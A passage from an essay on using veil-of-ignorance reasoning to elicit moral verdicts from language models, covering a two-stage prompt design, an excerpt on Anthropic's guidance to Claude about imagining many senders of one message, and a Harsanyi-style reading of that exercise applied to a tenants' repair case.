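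The two-stage design has another problem with models, because the selfish answer stays in the text the model works from. A model that has just written "send the engineer to the boiler" may give a matching verdict for that reason alone. Deleting that text would also remove the veil. Reversing the odds helps, as it did with people, but a developer should also insert a prewritten selfish answer in some runs and check whether the verdict changes to match it.

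### What Anthropic tells Claude about impartiality

The chapter on ethics in the January 2026 text of Anthropic's constitution does not mention a veil of ignorance or an impartial spectator, though later versions may. It says that Claude should not adopt a fixed ethical framework and should take moral intuitions seriously as "data points even when they resist systematic justification". This is a reason to keep plain labels, because a label given from behind the veil would leave out intuitions such as someone's sense that the manager owes Ruth the repair.

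The document contains an exercise that resembles a veil of ignorance. Claude usually can't verify who is writing to it, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best reply to all of them. If the message asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, most senders are probably curious or careful, and a warning helps them. Anthropic says Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to harm others.

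One can read this as Harsanyi's arithmetic applied to a policy. If a reply is worth *b* to each of 999 harmless senders and the remaining sender would use it to do harm *h*, the policy of answering is worth

$$999b - h$$

and Claude should decline when *h* is larger than 999*b*. Anthropic gives no such formula, and its separate list of absolute prohibitions would override one. But the exercise avoids two of the problems with an equal-odds veil. The uncertainty is real, because Claude does not know which of the 1,000 senders it is answering, whereas the bystander on the footbridge can see exactly who will die. Claude also has no place in the lottery, so nobody has to pretend that it is choosing for its own benefit.

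A human rater could apply the same exercise to the tenants' case by imagining every housing manager who has promised a repair and then heard that nine other flats are cold. The rater then has to decide what managers in general should do, taking into account all the tenants who plan their weekends around a manager's promise. Some raters would still send the engineer to the boiler instead of the promised repair.
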